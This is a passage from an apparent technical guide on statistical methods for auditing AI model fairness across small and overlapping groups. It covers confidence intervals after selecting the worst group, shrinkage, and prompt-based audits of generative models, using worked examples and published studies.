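If a lender's model refuses 90% of applicants, it will refuse every member of a group of 35 about 2.5% of the time by chance. A two-sided 5% test allows 2.5% in each direction, so a group needs roughly 35 members before even a 100% refusal rate can be statistically significant. The lender could therefore refuse every member of a group of 20, and the difference would not be significant.

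Ferrara and colleagues use a standard large-sample test when each group has at least 30 refusals and 30 acceptances, and a Bayesian test otherwise. The Bayesian test first assumes that all rates are equally plausible, then updates that assumption with the observed counts and checks whether the 95% interval for the difference in rates includes zero. They tried their method on COMPAS, a dataset about US criminal defendants, using 20 random splits into training and test data. For one small group, a simple rule that flags any difference above 10 points found a violation in about half the splits, while their method found none. Their method was more consistent, but for a group this small, its result means only that there was too little data to tell whether a violation exists.

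*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), which builds on this work, simulated data with a true gap of 15 points in the true positive rate, which is measured only on people who deserved a favourable decision. The test found the gap in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 such people, and in about 95% when it had 120.

The same paper tested models on real datasets. On COMPAS, an average of 27.3 out of 35 overlapping groups had a significant disparity. On German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, the average was 0.3 out of 31. The German Credit test set had only 500 people, compared with about 2,500 for COMPAS, so disparities were harder to detect and the lower count doesn't show that the credit model was fairer. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends calling groups "unresolved" when their samples are too small for a disparity to be detected reliably, and publishing their raw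 disparities, counts and minimum detectable differences.

The largest observed gaps can have the weakest evidence. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) audited models for 16 simulated diseases, with 12,000 invented patients for each. They measured the largest gap between groups in either true positive or false positive rates. They also used the number of patients with the disease in the smallest group to calculate a minimum detectable gap.

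| Attribute | Average gap | Patients with the disease in the smallest group | Minimum detectable gap | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and insurance combined | 70 points | 3 | 102 points | not tested |
| Race | 27 points | 9 | 60 points | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 19 points | 123 | 16 points | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 11 points | 30 | 33 points | 0 of 16 |
| Sex | 3 points | 149 | 15 points | 0 of 16 |

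The combination of race and insurance had the largest gap, but its minimum detectable gap was 102 points, which is larger than any possible gap. Roy and colleagues hadn't planned tests for combined attributes and don't present those gaps as findings. They caution that the result for age doesn't show that the models treat age groups equally, because the audit would usually have missed a gap smaller than 33 points.

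By the study's measure, 12 of the 15 single attributes were underpowered for the gap observed. I think the measure is too pessimistic, because ten of those 12 still had significant gaps in at least 11 diseases, which would be very unlikely if the audit had so little power. One reason may be that the largest gap doesn't always involve the smallest group. The measure still predicted significance better than the raw gap did, with a rank correlation of 0.78 against 0.56. All the patients are simulated, so the study is evidence about how audits behave and not about bias in medicine.

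### Getting more evidence about small groups

The most direct remedy is to test more people from small groups than a random sample would include. If Model P's measured rates are right, three sampling plans would each have roughly an 80% chance of showing that F is worse than E:

| Plan | People tested |
|---|---|
| Random sample of the population | about 82,000 |
| Equal numbers from all six groups | about 6,300 |
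| 500 from each group, then more from E and F only | about 4,400 |

Sampling equal numbers from each group makes the estimate of the overall rate less precise. With 1,050 people from each group, weighted by the groups' shares of the population, its standard error would be 0.37 points instead of the original audit's 0.23. That is a small loss of precision in exchange for learning which group is worst off. But oversampling only saves this much if the auditor knows who belongs to F before testing them. If the auditor has to contact people at random, finding 1,050 members of F would require contacting about 105,000 people, even if most of them never take the test.

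The two-stage plan is a simple form of adaptive sampling, in which the auditor uses early results to choose whom to test next. After testing 500 people from each group, the auditor could usually rule out A, B, C and D, and use the remaining tests on E and F. The figure of 4,400 includes a correction for testing the data twice. An auditor who runs an ordinary significance test after every batch and stops at the first significant result will have a false alarm rate far above 5%.

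*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses tests designed for repeated checking. In one version, the auditor trains a model on the results so far to predict where the system performs poorly, then samples from the suspected subgroup. If no large enough subgroup looks bad, the auditor explores more widely, favouring people for whom performance could plausibly be poor. This suits a search for failures nobody named in advance. But when the auditor can't sample exactly from the suspected subgroup, the failure may affect a smaller share of people than the audit was meant to cover.

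Adaptive methods can also neglect a group that happens to do well in the first few tests. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), which compares ways of choosing queries for language models, starts every method from the same stratified sample, balanced across groups where possible. Running a minimum number of tests on each group at the start is a sensible precaution in other audits too.

When more data isn't available, the auditor can pool groups. For example, merging E and F gives one group with an error rate of 14.7% and a standard error of 2.0 points. With five groups instead of six, each group has only four others to compare against, and the cutoff falls to 2.24 standard errors. The combined group is 2.5 standard errors worse than D, so it becomes the only candidate for the worst-off group.

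The pooled answer is clearer because the question is easier, and the auditor no longer learns whether E or F does worse. Pooling makes sense for groups that are likely to have similar problems, such as neighbouring age bands. If an auditor merged E and F because they had the two highest rates, the merged group would be certain to come out worst. Combining several years of results for the same group avoids this, as long as neither the model nor the people using it have changed much.

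Some groups will remain too small under any plan. For these, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends using evidence about the decision process: which features the model uses, how a protected attribute might affect them, and what the organisation is known to do. If a hiring tool deducts points for gaps in employment, an auditor can ask how that affects people who took time off for cancer treatment, even if only four of them applied.

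## Intervals and corrections after the worst group has been picked

A candidate set shows which groups might be worst off, but readers will also want to know how badly the model serves the group that came out worst, usually with a 95% confidence interval. For group F under Model P, the ordinary formula gives 18% plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 10.5% to 25.5%. An interval like this contains the true rate in about 95% of audits if the auditor chose F in advance, but it can do so in far fewer if the auditor chose F because it had the worst result.

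### Why the ordinary interval fails

Suppose several groups of equal size all have the same true error rate. Each group has a 2.5% chance of an observed rate more than 1.96 standard errors too high, which is enough for the ordinary 95% interval to miss the true rate. The group picked as worst is the one with the highest observed rate, so its interval misses if this happens to any of the groups.

| Groups | How often a "95%" interval for the worst one contains its true rate |
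|---|---|
| 2 | 95% |
| 6 | 86% |
| 10 | 78% |
| 50 | 28% |
| 100 | 8% |

Economists have the same problem when they report the most successful of several policies. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024), in *Inference on Winners*, call conventional intervals unreliable in such cases and develop replacements. The problem disappears when one option is far ahead of the rest, because chance then hardly affects which one the researcher picks. The problem still applies to F, which is only 1.1 standard errors ahead of E.

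### Splitting the data

The simplest correction is to choose the worst group using half of the people and estimate its error rate from the other half. The luck that made the group look bad in the first half doesn't affect the second, so the ordinary formula for the interval works. All the cases from one person must be in the same half.

Splitting the data reduces precision. If the second half contained 50 people from F and again showed 18% errors, the interval would run from 7.4% to 28.6%. The auditor is also more likely to choose the wrong group. If Model P's measured rates are exactly right, E has about a 13% chance of showing a higher error rate than F in the full data and about a 22% chance in half of it. Andrews and colleagues show that ordinary splitting wastes information, because the first half can still help estimate the chosen group's true rate.

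Splitting the data is most useful when the auditor has to search for groups. *Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects* (Huang, Tang and Kenney, 2026) uses one part of clinical trial data to find subgroups of patients who respond differently to a treatment, and a held-out part to estimate the effect in each. But an auditor who finds ten groups this way and reports only the worst has made a second selection, so the reported estimate is again subject to the winner's curse.

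### Simultaneous intervals

The auditor can avoid setting data aside by widening the intervals for all six groups until, in at least 95% of audits, all six contain their true values. This guarantee covers the worst group's interval, whichever group that turns out to be. A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error rate equally among the six groups, which widens each interval from 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate to 2.64. F's interval then runs from 7.9% to 28.1%.

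Zrnic and Fithian (2024) point out in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that this works however the group is chosen, even if the groups overlap. The intervals also bound the error rate of the group that is truly worst off, whichever that is. If all six intervals contain their groups' true rates, the worst group's rate can't be above the highest upper limit or below the highest lower limit. Both limits belong to F here, so the range is again 7.9% to 28.1%.

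The multiplier grows slowly, to 3.48 for 100 groups. Splitting the data in half widens the interval as much as a multiplier of 2.77 would, however many groups there are. The two methods therefore give equally wide intervals at about nine groups, and splitting gives narrower ones beyond that.

All these figures rely on a normal approximation, which is rough for 18 errors among 100 people. A Wilson interval, which handles small counts better, runs from 10.1% to 30.1% with the same correction. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses Wilson intervals for each subgroup of patients, but applies the Bonferroni correction only to its significance tests. The worst subgroup's interval in such an audit is therefore uncorrected.

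Zrnic and Fithian's own method, the zoom correction, can give much narrower intervals than Bonferroni. It gives all the close competitors the same margin in percentage points and uses almost none of the error allowance on groups that are clearly not the worst. For Model P the margin is 7.6 points. The estimates for A to D are so precise that they would almost never be wrong by that much, and E's would be about 0.1% of the time. That leaves nearly the whole 5% for F, whose interval is 10.4% to 25.6%, barely wider than the uncorrected one. If E had come out worst, it would have had the same 7.6-point margin instead of its ordinary 4.7, so the method favours small groups at the expense of larger ones. With 100 small groups of equal size and similar results, the intervals would be almost as wide as Bonferroni's.

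### Bounds for many groups at once

A Bonferroni correction treats "women" and "women over 65" as two unrelated groups, although they share members and their results tend to be wrong in the same direction. With hundreds of overlapping groups, this makes the intervals wider than they need to be. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap to account for the overlap:

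1. Draw a bootstrap sample from the people tested.
2. Recalculate every group's disparity, which is its error rate minus a target such as the overall rate.
3. Divide each group's change by a scale that depends on its size, and record the largest value across all groups.
4. Repeat this several hundred times, and find the value that 95% of the recorded maximums stay below. Multiply it by each group's scale to get that group's margin.

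Without the scale in step 3, the erratic results of the smallest groups would give every group the same huge margin. But the scale is hard to estimate for tiny groups, so the auditor sets a floor, which was 1% of the data in the paper's examples. As groups get smaller, the margin grows at the usual rate down to the floor and much faster below it. A group with 0.25% of the data gets a margin 16 times as wide as that of a group with 1%, whereas ordinary sampling error would only double it. Group F, with exactly 1%, is at the floor.

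The guarantee holds for large samples. In one simulation, bounds that should all hold at once 90% of the time did so 84% of the time with 100 cases, 81% with 200 and 88% with 1,600.

### Certifying and flagging

Cherian and Candès distinguish between certifying a group, where an auditor states that the model works well enough for it, and flagging a group, where the auditor states that its disparity exceeds some tolerance. A false certificate can leave people exposed to a bad model, whereas a false flag usually leads to an unnecessary investigation. Cherian and Candès therefore control the family-wise error rate (the probability of even one false statement) for certificates and the false discovery rate (the expected share of flags that are false) for flags.

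The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate. Suppose the auditor of Model P wants to flag every group whose error rate is more than 2 percentage points above the overall rate, so above 7.6%. Each group's p-value is the probability of observing an error rate at least as high as the group's if its true rate were exactly 7.6%. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5%/6, the second with twice that, and so on, then flags every group up to and including the last one whose p-value is at or below its limit.

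| Group | Error rate | p-value | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 18% | 0.003 | 0.008 | flagged |
| E | 13% | 0.012 | 0.017 | flagged |
| D | 9% | 0.073 | 0.025 | not flagged |
| C | 8% | 0.31 | 0.033 | not flagged |
| A and B | 4% and 5% | about 1 | 0.042 and 0.050 | not flagged |

A Bonferroni correction would hold every group to the first limit, 0.008, and flag only F. Under either rule, D is neither flagged nor certified. Its rate may be above 7.6%, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that it is.

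### The COMPAS audit

Cherian and Candès tried this on COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants on their risk of reoffending. They used records of 6,781 people and formed subgroups from race, sex and age. (They give the number of subgroups as 58 in one place and 48 in another.) A false positive was a person the tool rated high-risk who did not reoffend within two years. They flagged subgroups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average, with a false discovery rate of 10%.

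Earlier work had found a higher false positive rate for Black defendants. The new audit traced this mainly to younger Black defendants. It also flagged nearly every subgroup of people under 25, whatever their race, so a court that looked only at race would have missed the role of age.

The developer of COMPAS had argued that a different measure mattered more, the share of people rated high-risk who go on to reoffend. Cherian and Candès certified with 90% confidence that this share was at least 1.87 points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, so a high-risk rating was not less accurate for Black defendants. They also flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25 as subgroups for whom a high-risk rating was at least 5 points less accurate than average.

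Each of those three groups contains the next, so they may amount to one finding. The false discovery rate is less informative when groups overlap like this. If one real disparity produces nine flags, adding a false tenth flag raises the share of false flags to only 10%. Auditors should therefore report nested flags together.

The mathematical guarantee holds for groups that don't overlap, and for overlapping groups when the outcome is yes or no, provided the target rate is known. When Cherian and Candès broke these conditions in tests on census data, the share of false flags stayed well below 10%. Recent papers keep the Benjamini–Hochberg step but calculate the p-values differently. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) doesn't assume a particular distribution for the data, and *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) compares four tests on simulated audits with 26 groups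 of about 38 people each.

### Conditional and hybrid intervals

Andrews and colleagues correct for the selection directly. They study the highest of several results, which is what a worst error rate is. (An auditor who has accuracies can subtract them from 100%.)

F came out worst because its result was above E's 13%. If it had been lower, the auditor would be reporting on E instead. The conditional method therefore asks how surprising 18% would be among only those audits in which F's result is above 13%. If F's true rate is $\mu$ and its standard error is $\sigma$, the probability of 18% or more in those audits is

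$$\frac{Q\big((18-\mu)/\sigma\big)}{Q\big((13-\mu)/\sigma\big)}$$

where $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. The lower limit of the interval is the $\mu$ that makes this 2.5%, and the upper limit is the $\mu$ that makes it 97.5%. The $\mu$ that makes it 50% serves as a corrected estimate. For Model P the interval is 5.9% to 25.5% and the corrected estimate is 17.4%.

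The method works badly when the two worst groups have similar rates. Under Model Q, F has 11% and E has 10%. The corrected estimate for F falls to 5.0%, and the lower limit is −25%, which in practice means zero. A result just above the cutoff would look much the same whether the true rate was low or very low, so the data can rule out almost no low rates. Theorists have shown that these intervals have infinite average length.

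The hybrid method limits how wide the conditional interval can get. The auditor first calculates a simultaneous interval at 99.5% confidence, then applies the conditional method, assuming that the true rate is inside that interval. A small adjustment accounts for the 0.5% chance that this assumption is wrong.

| Interval for group F | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% to 25.5% | 4.9% to 17.1% |
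| Split sample, if the second half shows the same rate | 7.4% to 28.6% | 2.3% to 19.7% |
| Simultaneous, Bonferroni | 7.9% to 28.1% | 2.7% to 19.3% |
| Simultaneous, zoom correction | 10.4% to 25.6% | 4.8% to 17.2% |
| Conditional | 5.9% to 25.5% | 0% to 16.2% |
| Hybrid | 6.6% to 25.7% | 0.6% to 16.4% |

Andrews and colleagues applied their methods to an experiment in which a charity sent 50,083 fundraising letters in 37 versions. The best version raised $1.52 per letter, with an ordinary interval of $0.83 to $2.20. The simultaneous interval was $0.40 to $2.63, the conditional interval was −$47.66 to $1.42, and the hybrid interval was $0.19 to $1.47, which excludes the original estimate. In simulations based on the same data, the average for the winning version was too high essentially every time, typically by $0.61.

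The hybrid method's 95% coverage is an average over all the groups that might come out worst, so it isn't guaranteed for the particular group that did. If a group that the model serves well comes out worst by chance, the hybrid interval for that group will usually miss the true value. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) makes the same point. An auditor who plans to name F publicly, and wants a guarantee that holds across the audits in which F is named, needs the conditional interval even though it is wide.

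Both methods also assume normal errors with a known standard error. This assumption fits Model Q poorly near the lower limit, because if F's true rate were 1%, its standard error would be 1 point instead of 3. *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022) describes a method that doesn't need normality, but its intervals were wider on average than hybrid intervals in every setting that *Infer-and-widen, or not?* simulated.

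### Several groups, and groups found by a search

An auditor who reports on D, E and F together needs intervals that all contain their true values at the same time. In *Inference on Multiple Winners with Applications to Economic Mobility*, Petrou-Zeniou and Shaikh (2024) argue that the conditional and hybrid methods can't practically be extended to this case. Their method first puts confidence limits on the true differences between the groups. It then makes the intervals wide enough to cover the largest errors the selected groups would be likely to have for any differences within those limits. In simulations, its intervals were up to 27% shorter than plain simultaneous ones.

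If a search found the group, the correction has to cover every group searched. León and Anderson (2026), in *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery*, do this for clinical trials without splitting the data. They start from a fixed list of candidate subgroups, which has up to 136 entries for two continuous attributes with four cutoffs each. They repeatedly simulate new noise for all the candidates together, pick a new winner each time, and record how much the noise inflates its estimate. They subtract the average inflation from the original estimate, along with a smaller correction for the estimate's own bias.

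Their method has two conditions that auditors could easily break. First, the search must rank groups by the same number that the auditor reports. An auditor who searches by size-weighted deviation, as Kearns and colleagues do, and then reports the plain error rate breaks this condition. Second, the list of candidate groups must stay fixed. If a model generates the candidates, rerunning it on each simulated dataset produces a different list, so the correction no longer applies to the original one.

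### Shrinkage

The methods so far mostly leave the 18% alone and change the interval around it. Shrinkage changes the estimate itself, by pulling noisy results towards a common value. The standard version, empirical Bayes, estimates group $k$'s true rate as

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_k^2}\,(Y_k - m)$$

Here $Y_k$ is group $k$'s observed rate, $\sigma_k$ is its standard error, $m$ is an average of the group results, and $\tau$ is the spread of the true rates across groups. If $\sigma_k$ is small compared with $\tau$, the group's estimate stays close to $Y_k$.

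*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives formulas for $m$, $\tau$ and $\sigma_k$. For Model P, $m$ is 8.7% and $\tau$ is 2.8 points. F's estimate falls from 18% to 14.2%, which leaves it at 59% of its original distance from $m$. A's estimate moves by only 0.1 points.

That 14.2% depends heavily on the choice of standard error and estimator. Herlihy and colleagues assume that results vary equally from person to person in every group, which gives F a standard error of 2.3 points. With F's own standard error of 3.8 points, the estimate is 11.4%. The James–Stein estimator, an older method, pulls every group's estimate in by the same fraction regardless of the group's size and gives 17.6%. If a hospital had set a limit of 15%, F would fail under James–Stein and pass under the other two methods.

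Herlihy and colleagues also propose fitting a regression that predicts each group's result from its attributes, which is more flexible than pulling every group towards one average. The estimate for Hispanic women over 80 can then draw on the results for women, for Hispanic patients and for people over 80. The regression also includes a separate term for each group, so it can reproduce the raw results exactly if the data support them. A penalty on the size of the terms controls how far the estimates depart from a single average, and the auditor sets the penalty by checking how well the model predicts data left out of the fit.

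They tested this on a model that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They treated about 74,000 admissions as the truth and repeatedly drew samples of 5,000, each divided into 32 groups by race, age and sex. Nearly half of the groups had fewer than 25 people, and one sample had only six Hispanic women over 80. Structured regression, empirical Bayes and James–Stein all came much closer to the truth than the raw rates. The improvement was greatest in groups of 25 or fewer, where structured regression tended to do best. It was also the only one of the three for which they had a standard way to calculate intervals. Those intervals contained the truth about as often as they should, and were up to 20% narrower than ordinary ones.

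This is good evidence that shrinkage improves estimates on average over many groups, but shrinkage is most likely to fail for the worst-off group.

### How shrinkage can hide an outlier

Empirical Bayes can underestimate the error rate of a group that really is much worse than the others. In an audit of 100 groups of 40 people, suppose the true error rate is 5% in 99 groups and 25% in the last. If the last group has 10 errors, its raw rate is correct. If all 100 groups had a true rate of 5%, chance would produce a result that bad in only about one audit in 500, so the group's result would easily remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. But because the other 99 groups are alike, the estimated spread of true rates is only 2 points, so empirical Bayes treats most of the last group's excess as noise and estimates its error rate at about 10%.

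The formula assumes that true rates follow a bell curve, in which a group this far from the others would be practically impossible. Andrews and colleagues make the same criticism in a study of US neighbourhoods ranked by economic mobility. In that study, empirical Bayes reduced the winner's curse but did not remove it. In general, the method removes this bias only when the assumed distribution matches the real one.

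Structured regression can also hide a harm that affects only people with a particular combination of attributes. In the example with 400 applicants, race and sex taken separately predict a selection rate of 50% for all four groups, although the true rates are 70% and 30%. Adding a separate term for each group would probably reveal the difference with 100 people per group, but with only ten, the penalty could easily remove those terms.

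Herlihy and colleagues found less shrinkage when they reanalysed five commercial speech-recognition systems. Black men had the highest word error rate and white women the lowest. The regression moved both rates towards the middle, and moved them further when the researchers counted the 105 speakers instead of their 4,282 recordings, because the groups were then much smaller. When they counted recordings, they found clear evidence that Black men had more errors than their race and sex separately would predict, but this evidence was no longer clear when they counted speakers. Recordings of the same speaker aren't independent, so the analysis by speaker is more trustworthy.

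### Comparing two models on their worst group

F is the worst group under both models, with an error rate of 18% under Model P and 11% under Model Q. If the two results came from separate samples of 100 people, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{3.84^2+3.13^2}$, or 5.0 points. The difference of 7 points is 1.4 standard errors, which is weak evidence that Q is better for F. The ordinary 95% interval for the improvement runs from −2.7 to 16.7 points.

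The auditor tested both models on the same people, so the results are paired. Only the people whom one model got right and the other got wrong help show which model is better, and the two error rates don't determine how many such people there are.

| Both wrong | Only P wrong | Only Q wrong | Difference, in standard errors | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 9 | 1.4 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 10 | 3 | 1.9 | 0.09 |
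| 11 | 7 | 0 | 2.6 | 0.02 |

All three rows give error rates of 18% for P and 11% for Q. In the first row, the models mostly make mistakes on different people, so pairing their results gains nothing. In the last, Q corrects seven of P's mistakes and makes no new ones, which is fairly strong evidence of an improvement. An auditor who saves only the group rates can't tell these cases apart, so both models' results for each person are worth keeping.

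Pairing also prevents a misleading comparison. Suppose a developer builds Q because F did badly under P, tests Q on new people and compares the result with P's old 18%. That 18% was probably exaggerated, so P itself would tend to do better on the new people. The developer should therefore run both models on the new sample.

Comparing gaps is harder than comparing rates. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) studies audits that test an updated model and the original on the same people to see whether the gap between two groups has narrowed. In one example, the original model has no gap and the update creates one of 5 points. With 500 people in one group and 2,000 in the other, chance adds about 2 points to the original's measured gap and almost nothing to the update's, so the audit will on average report an increase of about 3 points instead of 5. Averaging ten such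 audits makes the result more precise but does not reduce this error. Testing both models on the same people makes the comparison more precise when both put the same group at a disadvantage and tend to make the same mistakes. When the update reverses which group is worse off, those shared mistakes make the comparison noisier.

Ceross and Zhu also compared two common ways of turning the same bootstrap results into an interval. In 2,000 simulated audits, switching from one to the other raised the number of correct firm conclusions from 78 to 376, but it also raised the number of wrong ones from 3 to 43. Of those 43, 13 were that disparity had fallen when it hadn't. They recommend reporting each group's rates next to any claim about the gap.

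### Which method suits which audit

Simultaneous intervals are the best default for an audit with a short list of named groups, because they are easy to explain and remain valid when a reader picks a group other than the one in the headline. If the groups differ greatly in size, as they do under Model P, the zoom correction is worth the extra work. With dozens or hundreds of overlapping groups, the bootstrap of Cherian and Candès is better. An internal team that can investigate every flag should control the false discovery rate. A company that wants to tell the public its model is safe for every group needs certificates.

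When a search found the group and there are too few people to set some aside for a fresh test, an auditor can use León and Anderson's correction, as long as the list of candidate groups was fixed in advance. Hybrid intervals suit an auditor who reports only the worst result, has groups large enough for the normal approximation and doesn't need a guarantee for the particular group named.

Shrinkage helps a developer prioritize among many small groups, because it stops the noisiest ones from always ranking first. It shouldn't replace the raw rate in a published audit. An auditor who publishes shrunken estimates should print the raw rates and group sizes beside them, and investigate any group whose estimate changed a lot.

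## Auditing generative models

Group F was hard to audit because only 100 people from it took the test. An auditor of a text or image generator can often avoid that problem by generating more outputs. If the prompt names the group, as in "write a story about a Muslim nurse", the auditor can collect a thousand outputs about each group. But outputs from the same prompt resemble each other, so a thousand of them may provide much less evidence than test results from a thousand people. The auditor also has to choose the prompts, decide what makes a free-text answer bad, and sometimes work out which group an output depicts.

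### Where the group appears

When the prompt names the group, the auditor can write one template and change only the identity, so any consistent difference between the outputs comes from that change. The identity can be explicit ("a woman who is Muslim") or implied by a name. If it is explicit, the model tends to write about the label itself. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026, *Position*) audited an open language model and found that at least 95% of the outputs about each group contained religious vocabulary, because the prompts had mentioned a religion. A name is more natural, but it may also suggest age, class or nationality, and the auditor can't tell which of these the model reacted to.

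The group can also be the one the user belongs to, as in the Rufus audit. When the prompts have to come from real users, small groups are as hard to study as they were for Model P.

Sometimes the group appears only in the output. If the prompt is "a portrait of a CEO", the generator determines the person's apparent sex and skin tone, and someone has to label each picture before anyone can count how many belong to each group.

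### Quality, representation and refusals

Output quality, refusal rate and how often each group appears in the outputs are three separate base metrics, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

An audit of representation needs a target. An auditor might want pictures of CEOs to show men and women equally often, or in the same proportions as among real CEOs. The auditor can't determine from the data which target is right, so they have to choose one and state it.

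Vladimirova and colleagues warn that many audits discard refusals as missing data. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 harmless requests about each of two groups.

| | Group G | Group H |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 5 | 40 |
| Stereotyped answers | 10 | 4 |
| Stereotyped share of the answers given | 10.5% | 6.7% |
| Acceptable answers per 100 requests | 85 | 56 |

An auditor who excludes the refusals will report that G fares worse, even though people asking about H are far less likely to get a usable answer. But a refusal is a failure only when the request is harmless. Refusing a request for an insult protects the group, so the auditor should test harmless and harmful requests separately.

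### Many outputs from few prompts

Suppose an auditor writes 20 prompts about one group and draws 50 outputs from each. Some prompts will invite stereotypes and others won't. The within-prompt correlation, $\rho$, measures how strongly the result depends on the prompt. It is 0 if two outputs from the same prompt are no more alike than two from different prompts, and 1 if all outputs from a prompt get the same result. With $k$ prompts and $m$ outputs from each, the outputs carry as much information as

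$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For $\rho$ = 0.3, the auditor's 1,000 outputs are worth 1,000 / 15.7, or about 64.

| Prompts | Outputs per prompt | Total outputs | Equivalent independent outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 54 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 64 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 66 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 455 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If outputs from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the equivalent number of independent outputs from 20 prompts cannot exceed 20 / 0.3, or about 67, however many outputs the auditor draws. With 50 outputs per prompt, 10% of them bad, the standard error is 3.8 percentage points, while the formula for independent cases would give 0.9. Adding prompts therefore improves precision much more than drawing more outputs per prompt.

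This calculation applies when the 20 prompts are a sample from a larger set of similar ones. If a product offers exactly 20 buttons that each send a fixed prompt, the auditor has tested every prompt users can send. Only the variation between outputs from the same prompt then matters, and all 1,000 outputs count toward the sample size.

A correlation of 0.3 is not especially high. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) tested six models on 448 multiple-choice questions, asking each question 20 times under identical settings. The average and spread of the models' accuracy across questions imply a within-question correlation of about 0.46 for Llama 3, the least consistent model, and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Twenty answers to one question were therefore worth about two independent answers from Llama 3 and fewer than one and a half from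 Gemini. Free text varies more in its wording, but the same prompt may still produce the same stereotype each time. A small pilot with several outputs per prompt lets an auditor estimate $\rho$ before deciding how to split the budget between prompts and repeated outputs.

Using the same templates for every group can make comparisons between groups more precise than the formula implies. A template that tends to elicit stereotypes about everyone raises all the groups' rates, and most of this increase cancels when the auditor subtracts one rate from another. For a bootstrap to reflect this gain in precision, the auditor should resample whole templates, keeping each template's outputs for all groups together.

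Repeated sampling also changes results that depend on the worst output. Boufaied and colleagues flagged a question if any of its 20 answers was wrong and matched a stereotype. If the chance of such an answer is 5% each time, the chance of at least one in 20 independent answers is 64%. Models are comparable on this measure only if they answered each question the same number of times.

### The same model under four kinds of prompt

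In a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Vladimirova and colleagues set out to show how much an audit's conclusion depends on its prompts. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, with prompts about Christian men, Muslim men, Christian women and Muslim women. The prompts came in four families: a profile of a job applicant, a story, a list of bullet points about a workplace incident, and an HR memo assessing a candidate. Each family had five wordings and four occupations (CEO, nurse, engineer and teacher). They generated five outputs per prompt at each of two temperatures (the setting that controls randomness), for 3,200 in all.

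A program flagged an output as stereotyped if it contained any of 12 words, such as "submissive" or "fanatical". Averaged over all prompts, the gap between the highest and lowest group rates was 5.1 points for these words, 6.0 points for titles such as "Mrs." and about 0.1 points for refusals. The results differed greatly between families.

| Prompt family | Christian men | Muslim men | Christian women | Muslim women |
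|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job-applicant profile | 6.5% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Story | 21.0% | 23.0% | 18.5% | 13.5% |
| Workplace incident | 4.0% | 13.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| HR memo | 0.5% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| All four families | 8.0% | 10.4% | 6.6% | 5.3% |

An auditor who flags any group with a rate above 5% would flag every group in the stories and none in the HR memos. Two auditors, one using only the stories and the other only the HR memos, could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

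For the HR memos, the project page, Criteo AI Lab's *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026), gives a highest group rate of 6.5% in its text but 4.0% in its table. The paper has the same contradiction, and its appendix attributes the 6.5% to Muslim women. That rate would make Muslim women's average over the four families 6.6%, but the paper reports 5.3%, which fits the 1.0% HR-memo rate for Muslim women in its detailed table. The highest HR-memo rate is therefore 4.0%, for Muslim men. The 6.5% is the rate for Christian men in the job-applicant profiles.

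An auditor who looked only at the small gaps between the groups' overall rates would miss that all four rates are above the 5% limit. Applying the limit to these averages would already have flagged the model, although they hide how much the rates depend on the prompt.

Each rate for one group and family comes from 20 prompts with 10 outputs each. If $\rho$ is 0.3, those 200 outputs carry about as much information as 54 independent ones, and the standard error for Muslim men is 5.7 points in the stories and 2.7 in the HR memos. The two rates differ by 19 points, or about three standard errors, so the prompt family very probably matters. But the HR memo rate of 4.0%, with a standard error of 2.7 points, doesn't show that the true rate is below the 5% limit. At the lower temperature alone, the rate for HR memos about Muslim men was 7%, which is over the limit. Each prompt supplied five of those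 100 memos, so the seven flagged ones could have come from just two prompts.

Vladimirova and colleagues also reran one wording per family with five random seeds, and the worst group's rate ranged from 9.4% to 12.5%. They present this as evidence that chance can change a verdict near the limit. That is true in general, but each seed produced 32 outputs per group, so the range is the difference between three flagged outputs and four.

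Part of the difference between families is probably unrelated to identity. The list of stereotyped words includes "quiet", "emotional" and "traditional", which are more likely in a story about a nurse's first week than in a memo, and the stories were also about 30% longer. An auditor can check this by running every template without a religion or gender and measuring how far each group's rate exceeds that baseline. Differences within a family are easier to interpret. The largest is the 11.5-point gap between Muslim men and Christian women in the workplace incidents, even though the stories have higher rates for every group.

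The auditor also has to decide how to weight the families, as the auditor of Model P did with the groups. If a company's users ask for nine HR memos for every story, the rate for Muslim men is 5.9%, compared with 10.4% when all four families count equally. A stereotype in a memo may also do more harm than one in a story, because someone may use the memo to decide whom to hire.

### Fairness Cards

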